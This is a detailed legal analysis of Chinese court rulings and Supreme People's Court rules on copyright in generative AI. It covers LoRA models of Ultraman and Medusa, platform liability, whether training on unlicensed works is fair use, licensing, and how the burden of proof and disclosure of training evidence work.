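The court discussed training when it decided how much Shuimu had to delete. Shuimu had to remove published pictures that infringed, and LoRA models containing the original features of Ultraman's design. The court rejected SCLA's wider request to remove everything connected with Ultraman, because users might be keeping pictures for their own study or enjoyment, and SCLA or its licensees might be using the platform themselves. Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Jincheng Tongda, quote the passage in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*.

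The court added that generative AI in principle uses earlier works in training to learn from them. It extracts rules, structures and patterns that help to create something new, keeps the works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Such training may be fair use, the court said, if there is no evidence of any of the following:

- the purpose was to use the work's original expression;
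- the training affected the normal use of the work;
- the training unreasonably harmed the owner's legitimate interests.

CMS describes the judgment as an important breakthrough and the first in China to find that training generative AI is fair use. It explains the reasoning as a policy of being lenient about data collection and training but strict about outputs and how people use them.

That reading overstates the passage. The court described training a general model on many works, but the models in this case were trained on a single character so that people could draw that character. Their whole purpose was to reproduce the original expression, so an Ultraman LoRA model would probably fail the court's own first condition. Cai and Qiu report that the appeal court expressly declined to discuss fair use because SCLA had appealed on other points. The passage helped to justify the refusal to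 order wider deletion, so it is more than an aside, but it is still the view of one first-instance court.

According to the China chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, by the firm Haiwen & Partners, the judgment created no general exception for training, but it suggests that courts have some room to allow uses that analyse works without reproducing their expression.

### Medusa in the Jinshan District People's Court

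The Shanghai case concerned Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series "Battle Through the Heavens". A user surnamed Li put more than twenty screenshots of her in a picture pack and used the platform's "Train LoRA" function to create two Medusa models, which Li published and sold. Other users could then generate pictures of Medusa identical or substantially similar to the original. The copyright owner sued both Li and the platform's operator, which published accounts call H Company.

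On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held that Li had directly infringed the rights of reproduction and communication through information networks. It ordered Li to pay 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The court found copying at nearly every stage, from collecting the screenshots to training, publishing and using the models, as summarised in HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. Li had also posted albums, short videos and other material online.

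The owner's claim under the right of adaptation failed because an adaptation must itself be original, and the court held that Li had put too little human creativity into the models and pictures for them to count as works. Zhao Chenxi and Ruan Kaixin (2026), of East China University of Political Science and Law, defend this holding in *如何认定AI模型生成平台的著作权侵权责任*. They argue that a prompt is only an idea and that the model determines the expression. If a person later reworked the picture creatively, the result could still be an adaptation.

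This conflicts with the Guangzhou judgment, in which the court treated seven AI pictures as unauthorised adaptations without considering whether a human had created anything. It also means the Jinshan court had to take a position on copyrightability, which the Opinions leave open, to decide which right Li had infringed. The disagreement rarely affects who wins, because a picture that keeps a character's protected features can still infringe the right of reproduction.

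The court concluded that H Company was not liable because it had taken the necessary measures and was not at fault. The company had told users not to infringe, set up complaint and review procedures, removed the models promptly, updated its screening and forwarded the owner's notices to the user.

### The appeal: copying happens when the work reappears

Li appealed, and on 29 April 2026 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) confirms that Li was liable and the platform was not. But the appeal judges changed the reasoning about reproduction.

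Cai and Qiu described reproduction as fixing a work in a new copy that can directly or indirectly present the work again, and called the reproduction right in essence a "right of re-presentation". Putting Medusa's pictures into the training process therefore did not infringe this right by itself, because nobody could yet encounter the work through the model. The infringement occurred only when the LoRA model, at a user's command, generated something substantially similar to the pictures Li had put in.

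The court supported this by saying that a LoRA model retains a low-rank statistical compression of the pictures, not an encoding of them, and that a trained model does not necessarily reproduce what it was trained on. The B and A matrices do contain far too few numbers to store a large collection of pictures exactly. But when a LoRA is trained on some twenty pictures of one character, the matrices can capture her face and costume well enough for the model to draw them on request, so the court's argument is weaker for this kind of model than for almost any other.

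The ruling contradicted the prediction 叶 and colleagues had published thirteen days earlier, that courts would probably treat training as reproduction. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 10 of the Copyright Law, which counts digitising a work as copying whether or not anybody else sees the result. The court's definition also refers to copying for profit, a condition Article 10 does not contain.

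Li's screenshots are the clearest difficulty. A saved screenshot fixes the picture in a new file that anyone can open and view, so it seems to meet even the appeal court's definition. An owner could accept that training is not copying and still sue over the files collected for it.

It is also unclear who makes the copy when one person trains the model and a stranger types the prompt. The appeal court held Li liable, which makes sense when a person publishes a model made to draw Medusa. Under the Shanghai reasoning, there would be no reproduction yet if someone uploaded such a model and nobody used it. The Hangzhou court, however, ordered the deletion of the LoRA models themselves because they contained Ultraman's original features. The difference between the two approaches is small in practice, because users normally publish a model with sample pictures, which are already outputs.

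### Why one platform paid and the other did not

| | Hangzhou: Ultraman | Shanghai: Medusa |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's role | Provided training and image generation; promoted Ultraman models on its homepage | Provided training and image generation; did not itself copy or publish the character |
| Profit | Sold memberships and points; rewarded users for publishing models | Li sold the models; H Company's earnings do not feature in the reported reasons |
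| Knowledge | Should have known, because the character was famous and the models were on the homepage | Not at fault, because ordinary attention would not have revealed the infringement |
| Measures | Declined to review uploads; no clearly prominent complaints channel; acted only after the lawsuit | Report function, review before publication, prompt removal after notice |
| Outcome | Platform liable for contributory infringement, 30,000 yuan; upheld on appeal | User liable for direct infringement, 50,000 yuan; platform not liable; upheld on appeal |

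The two platforms did much the same thing technically, and the courts agreed that neither infringed directly. The Shanghai appeal judges also cleared H Company of contributory infringement, mainly because it had taken measures before and after the notice and because the infringement was not obvious, since deciding whether the generated pictures were substantially similar to Medusa took considerable judgment.

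Zhao Chenxi and Ruan add that only certain animation fans know this Medusa. Unlike "Ultraman", the word has other meanings (the figure from Greek myth, songs and a variety of plant), so the name alone would not have alerted a reviewer.

The argument about the name is sound but limited, because a model page normally shows pictures too. MLex describes the character as popular, so a reviewer who follows Chinese animation could have recognised her. The decision therefore depends on assuming a reviewer of average knowledge, which is generous to a company whose business is generating pictures. It is easier to defend on the ground that H Company removed the models as soon as the owner complained.

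Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), in a contribution by LeanWill Law Firm, attributes H Company's success to its complaints mechanism and the intellectual property clauses in its user agreement. Those can't be the whole explanation, since Shuimu also claimed to have such clauses and a removal procedure. Homepage placement probably mattered more. Even with an excellent complaints mechanism, Shuimu would still have been recommending a famous character it had no licence to use. If H Company had displayed the Medusa models under "IP Works", it could hardly have argued that only an expert would notice a problem.

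### The two cases under Article 12

The Hangzhou court used most of the factors that Article 12 later listed. It considered the type of service, where the training pictures came from, what each side had done, the measures that had not been taken, and the profit. It said little about the remaining factor, the characteristics of the industry. The Shanghai courts focused on the type of service, participation, measures, and the fact that Li had supplied the pictures.

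Both courts also relied on how obvious the infringement was, which explains more of the difference between the cases than any factor Article 12 names. Judges can still consider obviousness because the article's list, as printed in People's Court Daily, ends with "and other factors", and any sensible assessment of a company's duty of care has to consider what the company could have noticed.

The Hangzhou platform would almost certainly lose again today. But SCLA would have more reason to sue the users who trained the models, because Article 12 also names users. Hogan Lovells points out that the Hangzhou court did not clearly divide responsibility between the platform and the others involved. It also argues that it would be unreasonable to give a deeply involved user the copyright in a picture and then make the platform bear most of the liability for it.

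Dividing liability might not reduce what Shuimu has to pay SCLA, because liability under Article 1197 of the Civil Code is joint and several and SCLA could still collect the full sum from the platform. The division would matter when Shuimu tried to recover part of the money from its users, many of whom would be hobbyists with little money. The developer of an open-source base model would probably not be liable, since the Ultraman features came from the users' pictures.

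The Medusa case would very likely have the same result. Li knew the character, since the screenshots came from the series, and selling the models rules out a private-use defence. H Company's quick removal still counts as a necessary measure. The profit factor could count against H Company if the owner showed that the company took a share of Li's sales, but a modest commission would probably not outweigh everything else.

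Judges in Jinshan do not seem to think the Opinions have changed the position. On 13 November 2026 Tang Ruoyu, a judge in the court's civil division, told a press conference that the safe harbour protects AI platforms that act promptly on a notice, according to Zhu Yuan and Tang Lei (2026) in *AI侵权怎么判？*. The judge was explaining a case, not ruling on Article 12, but the explanation is useful evidence of how one court reads the law after September.

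Tang's summary leaves out the red flag rule, which decided the Hangzhou case. That rule could also make H Company liable if a second Medusa model appears, because the company has already dealt with one complaint about Medusa and would find it harder to argue that the new model was difficult to recognise.

### What lawyers tell platforms to do

Ma and colleagues conclude from the cases that a platform is not a direct infringer if its users upload the pictures, write the prompts and publish the results, because the platform neither supplies the infringing data nor controls what users generate. They also conclude that a platform does not have to screen every upload and prompt in advance, because that would be an undue burden and would hold the industry back.

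The first conclusion fits both judgments, but the second needs care. Although no court imposed a general duty to screen, a platform that doesn't review uploads risks having that held against it. The Hangzhou court counted Shuimu's refusal to review uploads against it, and Shuimu lost. The Shanghai appeal court counted H Company's review before publication in its favour.

Haiwen & Partners, writing in early September 2026, give more demanding advice in the Chambers guide. Courts look at how much control the provider has, whether it profits directly, how prominent the character is, and whether the provider took feasible preventive steps beyond deleting content after a notice. Courts do not require filters, human review and complaints procedures in every case, because they weigh the costs of these measures against their benefits. On that approach, a small platform could reasonably begin with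 a list of the best-known characters and check its recommended models by hand, since it has chosen to promote them.

In *大模型"吃"了全网的语料* (Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu, 2026), Fu Gang, a partner in the Shanghai office of the law firm Dacheng, recommends controls at every stage, from acquiring and cleaning data through training and fine-tuning to outputs and complaints. He would ask of any model, among other things, whether it can reliably reproduce protected expression and whether the company filters its data, blocks reproduction and handles complaints. The Hangzhou court asked the first of these questions about the Ultraman add-on. A platform can easily answer it by running a few prompts through each popular model before recommending that model.

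Cai and Qiu, writing in late November, tell companies not to wait for the rules to become clear. They also warn against stretching the judgments to cover companies that train their own models. They say that in all three Chinese cases users supplied the training material and the outputs could be compared with a particular work. In Guangzhou, however, an outside developer had trained the model, and users supplied the material only in Hangzhou and Shanghai. Neither of those two cases settles what happens when a developer trains on lawfully obtained works and its model's output resembles none of them.

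A platform could also obtain licences. Li Zonghui, a professor at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told Shanghai Securities News in November 2026 that second-stage training tends to use high-quality material from one field, much of it likely to be in copyright. He considers collective licensing one of the safer routes for specialised models. But Haiwen & Partners note that no established collective scheme in China yet gives AI developers broad licences at scale, so a platform that wants to offer an Ultraman model would have to negotiate with SCLA directly.

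Haiwen & Partners explain that user agreement terms shifting responsibility to the user mainly govern the relationship between user and platform, and generally cannot defeat a copyright owner's claim. The wording of these terms can still affect whether a platform is found at fault. H Company's notices to users helped show that it had been careful, while Shuimu's statement that it would not review uploads became evidence against it.

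## Training on unlicensed works: the first question left open

The Supreme People's Court declined to decide whether the developer of a large general model infringes copyright by training it on unlicensed works. Such a developer copies millions of works, often without permission, and may not intend the model to reproduce any of them. Users in Hangzhou and Shanghai, by contrast, trained their models on pictures of a single character.

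### The two positions in the official commentary

安 reports the arguments on each side as the commentary records them. Those who would allow training on unlicensed works want courts either to apply fair use, which excuses certain unlicensed uses, or to hold that training does not infringe in the first place. They compare training to human learning, and say that it does not affect the normal use of works and usually reproduces nothing. They also argue that there are so many works, with such widely scattered owners, that licensing them one by one would cost enough to hold back AI.

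Opponents answer that a model can sometimes reproduce a work from its training data or generate content that competes with it. They also argue that training varies too much for one rule, because the type of training and its commercial purpose affect how strongly the law should protect a work. They add that the exceptions in the Copyright Law and its regulations do not cover training.

The comparison with human learning is weaker than it sounds. Copyright restricts copying but not reading, and a company that photocopied a library to educate its staff would still have copied it. The argument about licensing costs is stronger, since even a willing developer could not find the owner of every web page. But that argument supports a statutory licence about as well as it supports free use. Under a statutory licence, anyone may use a work for a set fee without asking.

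The opponents' point about competition also needs qualifying. A model that writes passable thrillers competes with novelists, but its output infringes only if it takes protected expression. Their point about variety supports a more detailed rule, since someone can want research and commercial training treated differently without wanting to ban either. The argument from the statute is the hardest to answer.

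### Which copies training makes

Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin describe the training process in *从技术本位到利益平衡* (2025). A developer first copies digital works into a dataset, then creates a model with random weights and trains it until the weights reflect patterns of expression in the dataset. A copy of a work could therefore exist in the dataset, in the computer's memory during training, or in the finished weights.

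The dataset is the easiest to classify. 叶 and colleagues explain that a copy in the copyright sense must be fixed in a physical medium in a relatively stable way. A developer that collects works with a crawler and saves them on a hard disk has made such copies.

The same lawyers would exclude works that a computer loads into memory or a cache, analyses and then deletes. China opposed treating these temporary copies as reproduction when negotiating the WIPO Copyright Treaty and again when drafting its own regulations on online dissemination. The exclusion would not cover copies that are kept. A Shanghai court held that the operator of Yicha, a website that converted web pages containing novels, had reproduced the novels because it kept the converted text on its server after sending it to the reader.

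A developer could try to stay within the exclusion by passing works through memory without saving them. That would be awkward, because developers clean and filter their data before training and often want to use it again. Without stored data, a developer might also find it harder to document its sources, which the Opinions require when it denies infringement.

A developer whose model never reproduces a work could defend the weights by citing the Shanghai appeal court's view that copying happens only at output. The files saved in the dataset would still be a problem, like Li's screenshots of Medusa. Most large-scale training therefore probably involves at least one act of reproduction, for which the developer needs an exception.

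### Article 24 and its closed list

Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists twelve situations in which people may use a work without permission or payment. A thirteenth item covers other situations that "laws and administrative regulations" provide for. Even a use on the list must not affect the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Together these requirements form the three-step test, which comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty:

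1. The use falls within one of the specified situations.
2. It does not conflict with the normal use of the work.
3. It does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

Of the listed situations, private study and teaching or scientific research come closest to training. A company building a commercial product can hardly claim the exception for private study. The exception for teaching and scientific research allows teachers and researchers to make a small number of copies for their own use, and the dataset of a large commercial model does not fit that description.

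Cai and Qiu therefore conclude that training on lawfully obtained but unlicensed works fails at the first step, so a court does not reach the question of harm. They also treat training on unlawfully obtained works as infringement. On their reading, how a developer obtained the works would not decide whether it infringed, though it could still affect fault and damages.

Developers whose use is not on the list can turn to a 2011 policy document from the Supreme People's Court, Fa Fa [2011] No. 18. In Article 8, the Court allowed judges to find fair use in special circumstances where innovation and commercial development make it necessary. Judges are to consider the purpose and nature of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. These factors closely resemble the four in American fair use law, which has no closed list.

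According to Cai and Qiu, commentators disagree about what Article 8 permits. Some think the Court borrowed the American approach. Others think the factors at most help a judge decide whether a use passes the first step, since the article begins with an instruction to courts to apply the existing exceptions properly.

Both sides can cite a novelist's suit against Google over book scanning. In 2013 the Beijing High People's Court accepted that a use outside the statutory list could be fair in special circumstances. But it required Google to prove those circumstances, and held that scanning the whole book infringed copyright even though Google showed the public only short extracts. Building a training dataset closely resembles this scanning because the company also copies the entire work and normally shows the public none of it.

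The legislature amended the Copyright Law in 2020, adding the thirteenth item and limiting it to exceptions provided by laws and administrative regulations. A judge who relied on the 2011 document today would have to explain how a court's policy document could add an exception that the amended statute leaves to the legislature and the State Council, China's cabinet. The Hangzhou court did not resolve this difficulty when it suggested that training may be fair use.

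If a court got past the first step, it would have to assess harm. Liu Yunkai, in *人工智能训练作品的著作权合理使用进路* (2025), argues that training damages neither the value of the works nor the owners' lawful interests. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin object to deciding the matter from the technology alone. They would also consider the finished model's purpose, its developer's efforts to prevent infringing outputs, the type and quality of the works, and the stage of training.

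Their approach fits Article 24 better, because the second and third steps concern the effect on a particular work and its owner. Suppose one company trains a general chatbot on the open web, while another refines a model on a publisher's medical textbooks and sells it to students who would otherwise have bought the books. Both may use the same mathematics, but the publisher has a much stronger complaint against the second company.

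### What the 2023 rules add

Article 7 of the Interim Measures for generative AI requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property. Reading this as a ban on unlicensed training is circular, because the article forbids infringement, and whether training infringes is a question for the Copyright Law. The ministries that wrote the Measures could not have used them to create an exception either, because departmental rules rank below the administrative regulations mentioned in Article 24 of the Copyright Law.

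Two national standards issued in 2025 contain more detail. As 叶 and colleagues summarise them, a provider should keep records of the data it collects, hold valid contracts for data it buys, and follow the licences of open datasets. It should not collect data that others have clearly marked as off limits, for instance through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit.

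The lawyers read these standards as generally requiring authorisation, and fairly strictly. That reading seems too strong for pages collected from the open web. Under the standards, developers should keep a record of those pages and respect refusals, but they are not expressly required to get a licence for every page. The standards are also recommended rather than compulsory, but a developer that ignored them would have trouble persuading a judge that it had been careful.

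Senior judges may be more lenient about training than the statute suggests. Du Changhui, vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, told a forum in 2025 that protection should differ by stage. He favoured promoting access to data during pre-training, and giving more weight to owners' rights once a model generates content and people distribute it. His speech is not binding, but the approach he described resembles the Hangzhou court's.

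### Liu Xiaochun's proposal

Liu Xiaochun directs an internet law centre at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In an interview with 时, Liu proposed amending the Copyright Law or its implementing regulations to state that using works only within AI training, without separately using any particular work, is a "non-work use". English-speaking lawyers usually call this a non-expressive use. The theory is that the developer processes the work as data and does not use it for its expression, so copyright does not apply. As an alternative, Liu suggested adding training to the fair use exceptions.

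Liu would deal with outputs first, because infringement is easier to see there and the damage is easier to measure. Moving every duty to the training stage would also make small companies pay for rights checks they can't afford. Either version would solve the problem of the closed list, and the State Council could adopt either one in the implementing regulations without waiting for the legislature to amend the statute. The condition about particular works would probably exclude someone who trains a LoRA model on Medusa.

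Li An, of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, had developed a narrower version of the idea in *机器学习的版权规则*. Li separates non-expressive machine learning, which should carry no liability, from expressive learning, which the law should presume to infringe. Software that learns to recognise faces from photographs would be a natural example of the non-expressive kind. For expressive learning, Li's rules depend on what the developer is doing:

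- A developer that learns from the expression of the public at large would have a fair use exception, but owners could reserve their rights.
- A developer that imitates an individual author would need permission.
- Scientific research would be fair use.

Li's distinction is more convincing than a blanket "non-expressive" label. A chatbot that had learned nothing about how people express themselves would be useless, so it is hard to argue that its developer had no interest in expression. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025), in the journal of Shandong University of Science and Technology, also objects that the non-expressive route forces an all-or-nothing answer, while fair use lets courts adjust to the circumstances. Liu Xiaochun's alternative, a listed exception, avoids both problems.

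### The illustrators' suit over Trik

The Chinese lawsuit that most directly challenges a developer's AI training is about Trik, an image generator associated with the social platform Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote). Four illustrators who had posted their work on Xiaohongshu sued over the use of that work for training, complaining that Trik's pictures visibly imitated their work. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case on 20 June 2024.

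The court does not appear to have published a decision on the training question, and Cai and Qiu include none in their review of Chinese case law from late November 2026.

The outputs may be the harder part of the illustrators' case, because copyright does not protect style. If Trik's pictures share only a palette and drawing style with the illustrators' work, the claim will depend on training alone. The illustrators would then lose under the Shanghai appeal court's theory. If the Beijing court instead treats saving their pictures in a dataset as reproduction, they could win even if no output matches their work, unless the defendants have an exception or a licence.

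A platform in Xiaohongshu's position would naturally look to its user agreement for a licence, but Article 29 of the Copyright Law prevents a licensee from exercising rights that the owner has not expressly granted. Permission to display a picture to other users does not obviously include permission to train on it. Under one of the 2025 standards, a provider should also keep a record of authorisation when its training data comes from its users. Li Zonghui, in the Shanghai Securities News interview, calls the source of training data an important yardstick of infringement, and in this case the answer could depend on the wording of the user agreement.

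Film and television companies have begun to complain as well. In January 2025 Chinese media reported that the video platform iQIYI had sued MiniMax, a Shanghai developer whose products include a video generator, for using its material in training and generation without permission. iQIYI asked for only about 100,000 yuan, so it presumably wanted a ruling more than the money. Cai and Qiu's review includes no judgment in that case either. In February 2026 several parties accused ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 of infringement, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), but these accusations do not amount to a lawsuit in China.

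### How rights holders have responded

Some publishers have started printing a notice on the copyright page that forbids using the book for AI training and threatens legal action. Cheng Cheng, an editor who spoke to 时, admitted that the notice can hardly stop anyone but said it at least makes the publisher's attitude clear. Its legal effect is doubtful, because it is unnecessary if training already infringes and probably cannot make lawful training unlawful. It could still help show that a developer knew the owner objected. For online editions, a publisher would do better to use robots.txt as well, because the national standards refer specifically to such technical signals.

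In May 2026, 22 publishing and media organisations, including the Encyclopedia of China Publishing House, issued a joint initiative on building high-quality training data. Their principle is "authorise first, use later", and they want to create a collection of licensed texts with clear ownership that companies can use commercially. Publishers are not hostile to AI itself, and several train models on their own books.

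The initiative also bears on the argument about cost. If a developer could license a large collection in one transaction, it could no longer say that it would have to negotiate with every owner separately. Zhang Hongbo, director-general of the China Written Works Copyright Society, which manages authors' rights collectively, wants developers to obtain permission in advance and pay, and suggests they do so through package licences. Such licences would work for books and newspapers but do little for the millions of people who write online and belong to no such society.

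The market for licensing training data is still small. According to Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu, people in the industry knew of no large paid licensing deal made public in China by late August 2026. One person in publishing told them that many publishers had not yet noticed the issue and were rather passive about it. Developers have little reason to pay while the law is unsettled and their training data is hidden. The Court's silence therefore leaves the bargaining advantage with whoever already has the data.

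Regulators have concentrated on piracy, which is less disputed. In May 2026 the National Copyright Administration and three other government departments began the "Sword Net 2026" campaign against online piracy. They made AI a priority and said they would push for copyright compliance in training data. Someone who copies pirated e-books and sells them as a dataset infringes by making and distributing the copies, so the authorities can act without deciding whether training itself infringes. Fu Gang draws a similar distinction from the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, telling Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu that whether training is transformative and whether the data came from a lawful source are separate questions. The judge in that case found training on books to be fair use but rejected that defence for pirated copies.

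### Why public personal information got a rule

The Court did address training data in personal information law. Article 6 of the Opinions contains an explicit rule on public personal information, such as a name and job title that somebody has posted online. The statutes help explain the difference. Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law already lets companies process information that people have lawfully made public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person expressly refuses. A company needs consent if the processing would have a major impact on the person's rights. The Court could apply Article 27 to AI, but the Copyright Law gave it no comparable exception.

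Oddly, if a developer copies a personal blog, a judge has guidance on the use of the personal facts the blogger disclosed but none on the copying of the text. The developer could handle the personal information properly and still infringe the copyright in the text, because complying with one law does not excuse a breach of the other.

Even an explicit rule leaves room for dispute. Wang Wanqing, in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* (2026), supports the open use of public personal data, but finds that the permitted scope of scraping is unclear and that people struggle to control what happens to their information. Wang proposes that developers assess whether scraping is legitimate before they collect any data, and disclose their training data after launch so that people can intervene. Article 27 gives legal force to a person's express refusal, but no equivalent provision supports a publisher's notice against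 AI training. That would change if lawmakers adopted Li An's exception, which includes a right to opt out.

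## Proving and rebutting infringement: the evidence each side needs

Under the Opinions, a copyright owner has to present prima facie evidence, and a developer that denies infringement then has to open its records. An invented dispute shows how these rules apply. Lin, an illustrator, drew a heron that keeps a lighthouse, wears a yellow raincoat with a patch on the left pocket, and carries a brass lantern with one cracked pane. She posted the picture on her website in 2021. In 2026 she finds that a company's image generator produces a very similar bird, and she sues. The company trained the model and offers it on its own website, so it is both developer and provider.

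### Lin's first evidence

According to Beijing Youth Daily, Li Jian said at the press conference that an owner who sues a developer or provider must give evidence of preliminary facts, for example that the AI in question generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. Lin therefore also has to show that the heron is hers.

Ownership should be easy to prove. The Copyright Law presumes that the person whose name appears on a work is its author, unless somebody proves otherwise. Lin can also submit her sketches, the layered drawing file, the dated web page and a registration certificate if she has one. She drew the heron by hand, so she does not need the extra records that an artist who used AI would need to prove authorship.

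Li's list leaves out access, the other half of the traditional test for copying. This greatly helps Lin, who cannot inspect the company's dataset. 时 reported that SCLA's deletion request in Guangzhou failed partly for lack of direct evidence of training, but under Li's formula Lin can start a case about outputs without such evidence.

But his list is only illustrative, and a judge could still ask how the company might have come across the picture. Lin should be ready to show that her website was open to the public throughout. Her server logs may record the company's crawler downloading the file. Other people can imitate a crawler's name, so she should keep the network addresses too.

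### Recording how the image was made

A large model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt, as Zhou Jiahai explained in remarks that Cheng Zijiao (2026) reports in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a commentary in the Beijing News. Lin wants to prove that the resemblance came from the data and parameters, and the company will blame the prompt. Her record therefore has to show everything she contributed:

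- the exact prompt, any list of things the picture should leave out, and any image she uploaded for reference;
- the model's name and version, her account, and settings such as image size;
- the date and time, and the seed if the service displays it;
- the original output files as well as screenshots;
- every picture from the session, including those that look nothing like her heron.

Many image generators start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The seed is the number that determines the starting noise. The company can normally reproduce the picture, or something very close, by using the same model version, prompt, settings and seed, so it would struggle to claim that Lin had edited the file.

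Lin can ask a notary to watch the session and record it. Chinese courts accept notarised facts unless there is enough evidence to overturn them. A cheaper method is to store a time-stamped hash of each file on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on online litigation, a judge may find that data on a blockchain has not been altered since it was stored, if a technical check produces a match.

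A blockchain record can't show what happened to the data before it was recorded. If Lin retouched a picture in the afternoon and stamped it in the evening, the record would only prove the retouched version. A continuous screen recording that starts on a clean device solves most of this problem. The effort is worthwhile because courts do reject digital evidence. AnJie Broad Law Firm found in *数据载体型知识产权的司法杯葛兼论电子数据鉴定质证法* that exclusion of evidence is a more serious problem for intellectual property recorded as data, mainly because the evidence has too little probative force.

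Lin should finish this work before she complains, since the company may block the prompt as soon as it hears from her. She can then send the record with her notice and give her real identity, as Article 7 requires in personality rights cases. She can repeat the test a few weeks later to see whether the company has done anything.

Lin may have found the picture on a stranger's social media page rather than generating it herself. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require the service to write its name or code and a content number into the file's metadata, which can connect the picture to the company. But many websites remove metadata from uploaded files, and anyone with the right software can change it.

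### Why leading prompts weaken the evidence

Suppose Lin types "a heron keeping a lighthouse" a hundred times, and fourteen of the pictures have the yellow raincoat, the patched pocket and the cracked pane. This is very strong evidence. Another artist might well give a seaside bird a raincoat, but the patch and the crack are arbitrary, and Lin's prompt mentioned neither.

The output from a prompt with Lin's name and the picture's title is also good evidence. SCLA used the name "Ultraman" in Guangzhou, and the court accepted the results. A name contains no visual detail, so the details must have come from the service. The company could reply that ordinary customers have never heard of Lin and would not type her name. That is a reasonable argument about how much harm the model does, but it does not explain how the details of her heron got into the output.

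The evidence is much weaker if Lin describes the raincoat, the patch, the lantern and the crack in her prompt, because she has then asked for those similarities. Only features she left out of the prompt still count, such as the way the heron's neck curves around the lantern. If she uploads her own picture and asks for a variation, the result is almost no evidence about training, because any competent image editor could rework a picture it has just received.

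The number of attempts also matters. Fourteen matches in a hundred attempts are stronger evidence than one in five thousand, and if a claimant submits only the matches, the company can run the prompt itself and report the outputs that don't match. According to Xiong, a provider may have to change the model's parameters once the model reproduces a work reliably. A high rate of matches would therefore help Lin prove both where the picture came from and what the company should have done about it.

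### What the company has to produce

The key clause of Article 12 applies when an AI developer raises a defence of non-infringement. As 安 gives the wording, the court "shall order it to provide" (应当责令其提供) the sources of its training data, records of the training process, the model's mode of operation, the scientific theory it relies on, and similar supporting material.

Li Jian's summary differs from the clause in two ways. He said the developer should give evidence of the data sources, the training process and the mode of operation, which places the duty directly on the developer, whereas under the clause the judge has a duty to make an order. He also said the developer must add the scientific basis "where necessary", but the clause lists it with everything else. His qualification is sensible, since many cases will not need a scientific argument, but a judge has to start from the clause's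 text.

Zhao writes that a developer "may be required" to produce this evidence, which is weaker than the rule's "shall order". The judge's discretion probably lies in how much evidence to order, and in how much detail.

In Lin's case, evidence of data sources would include a list of the web pages the company crawled, contracts for the collections it bought and licences for the open datasets it used. The company would also have to search the pictures from these sources for the heron. A search that compares what pictures look like would find a smaller copy that the crawler might have saved from a fan's blog, while a search for Lin's exact file would miss it.

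The training records would show which data the company used to train each version of the model, what it filtered out and whether it removed duplicates. Duplicates matter because image models are more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in their data.

The mode of operation is how the service turns a prompt into a picture. Some services rewrite a short prompt into a longer one, or add a LoRA model, before the main model generates the picture. If the company's software turned Lin's five words into a description of a patched raincoat and a cracked lantern, the company supplied those details.

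To provide the scientific basis, an expert could run Lin's prompt on several other companies' models. If none produced a cracked lantern, it would be hard to call the detail a cliché. If they all did, the motif might be common, or all the companies might have trained on Lin's picture. Retraining the model without the heron picture and comparing the results would be a more rigorous test, but it would cost far more than the case is worth.

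How much of this evidence a judge needs depends on the defence. A company that says it never had the picture has to disclose its data, but if it only argues that the two birds look different, the judge can decide by comparing them. The term "non-infringement defence" covers both, but ordering the company to produce its training records in the second case would be expensive and nearly pointless.

Even before the Opinions, the company had to prove any licence or fair use it relied on. Article 59 of the Copyright Law requires an accused infringer who denies liability to provide evidence of the owner's permission or of a statutory exception.

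### Does the burden of proof move?

"Burden of proof" can mean the task of producing evidence, which can pass back and forth during a trial, or the risk of losing if a fact is still uncertain at the end. Article 12 clearly requires the developer to produce more of the evidence. Whether it also shifts the risk of losing to the developer would matter most in a close case.

Article 12 is best understood as a rule about producing evidence, although Li's verb, *juzheng* (to give evidence), can suggest that the developer carries the whole burden of proof. In 安's wording, the court orders the developer to provide material, with no statement that the developer loses if doubt remains. Under Article 3, the claimant generally has to prove fault. The Opinions also rank below a judicial interpretation, so it would be strange for them to reverse a burden that statutes and judicial interpretations allocate.

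This is still a significant change, because a party who wants a document from the other side normally has to apply to the court, identify the document and explain why it matters. Lin would struggle to identify a training log she has never seen, but under Article 12 the company's own defence triggers the order.

Xiao Youdan told 安 that this was the most groundbreaking part of the rules on AI infringement. In Xiao's reading, the Court has attached a compulsory duty of disclosure to the defence, which lets judges see into the AI "black box". That is a fair description of what happens in a lawsuit, but the duty is limited. A developer owes it only if someone has sued with enough prima facie evidence and the developer contests infringement. The developer discloses to the court and the other party, so the public may learn nothing.

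Before the Court acted, Ma Yide and Wang Ting (2025) compared China with the European Union in *人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制*. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which an illustrator can read before deciding whether to sue. Ma and Wang found that China had no detailed transparency rules of this kind and that companies could not tell exactly what compliance required. Article 12 does not fill that gap, so Lin has to sue before she can get any information about the training content.

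### If the company stays silent

Cheng reports that the Opinions also allow a court to act when a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand them over. The court may then accept the other side's claim that the evidence is unfavourable to the holder. The Supreme People's Court's general rules on civil evidence already allowed this inference. Its 2020 rules on evidence in intellectual property cases also cover a party that submits false evidence, destroys evidence or makes it unusable.

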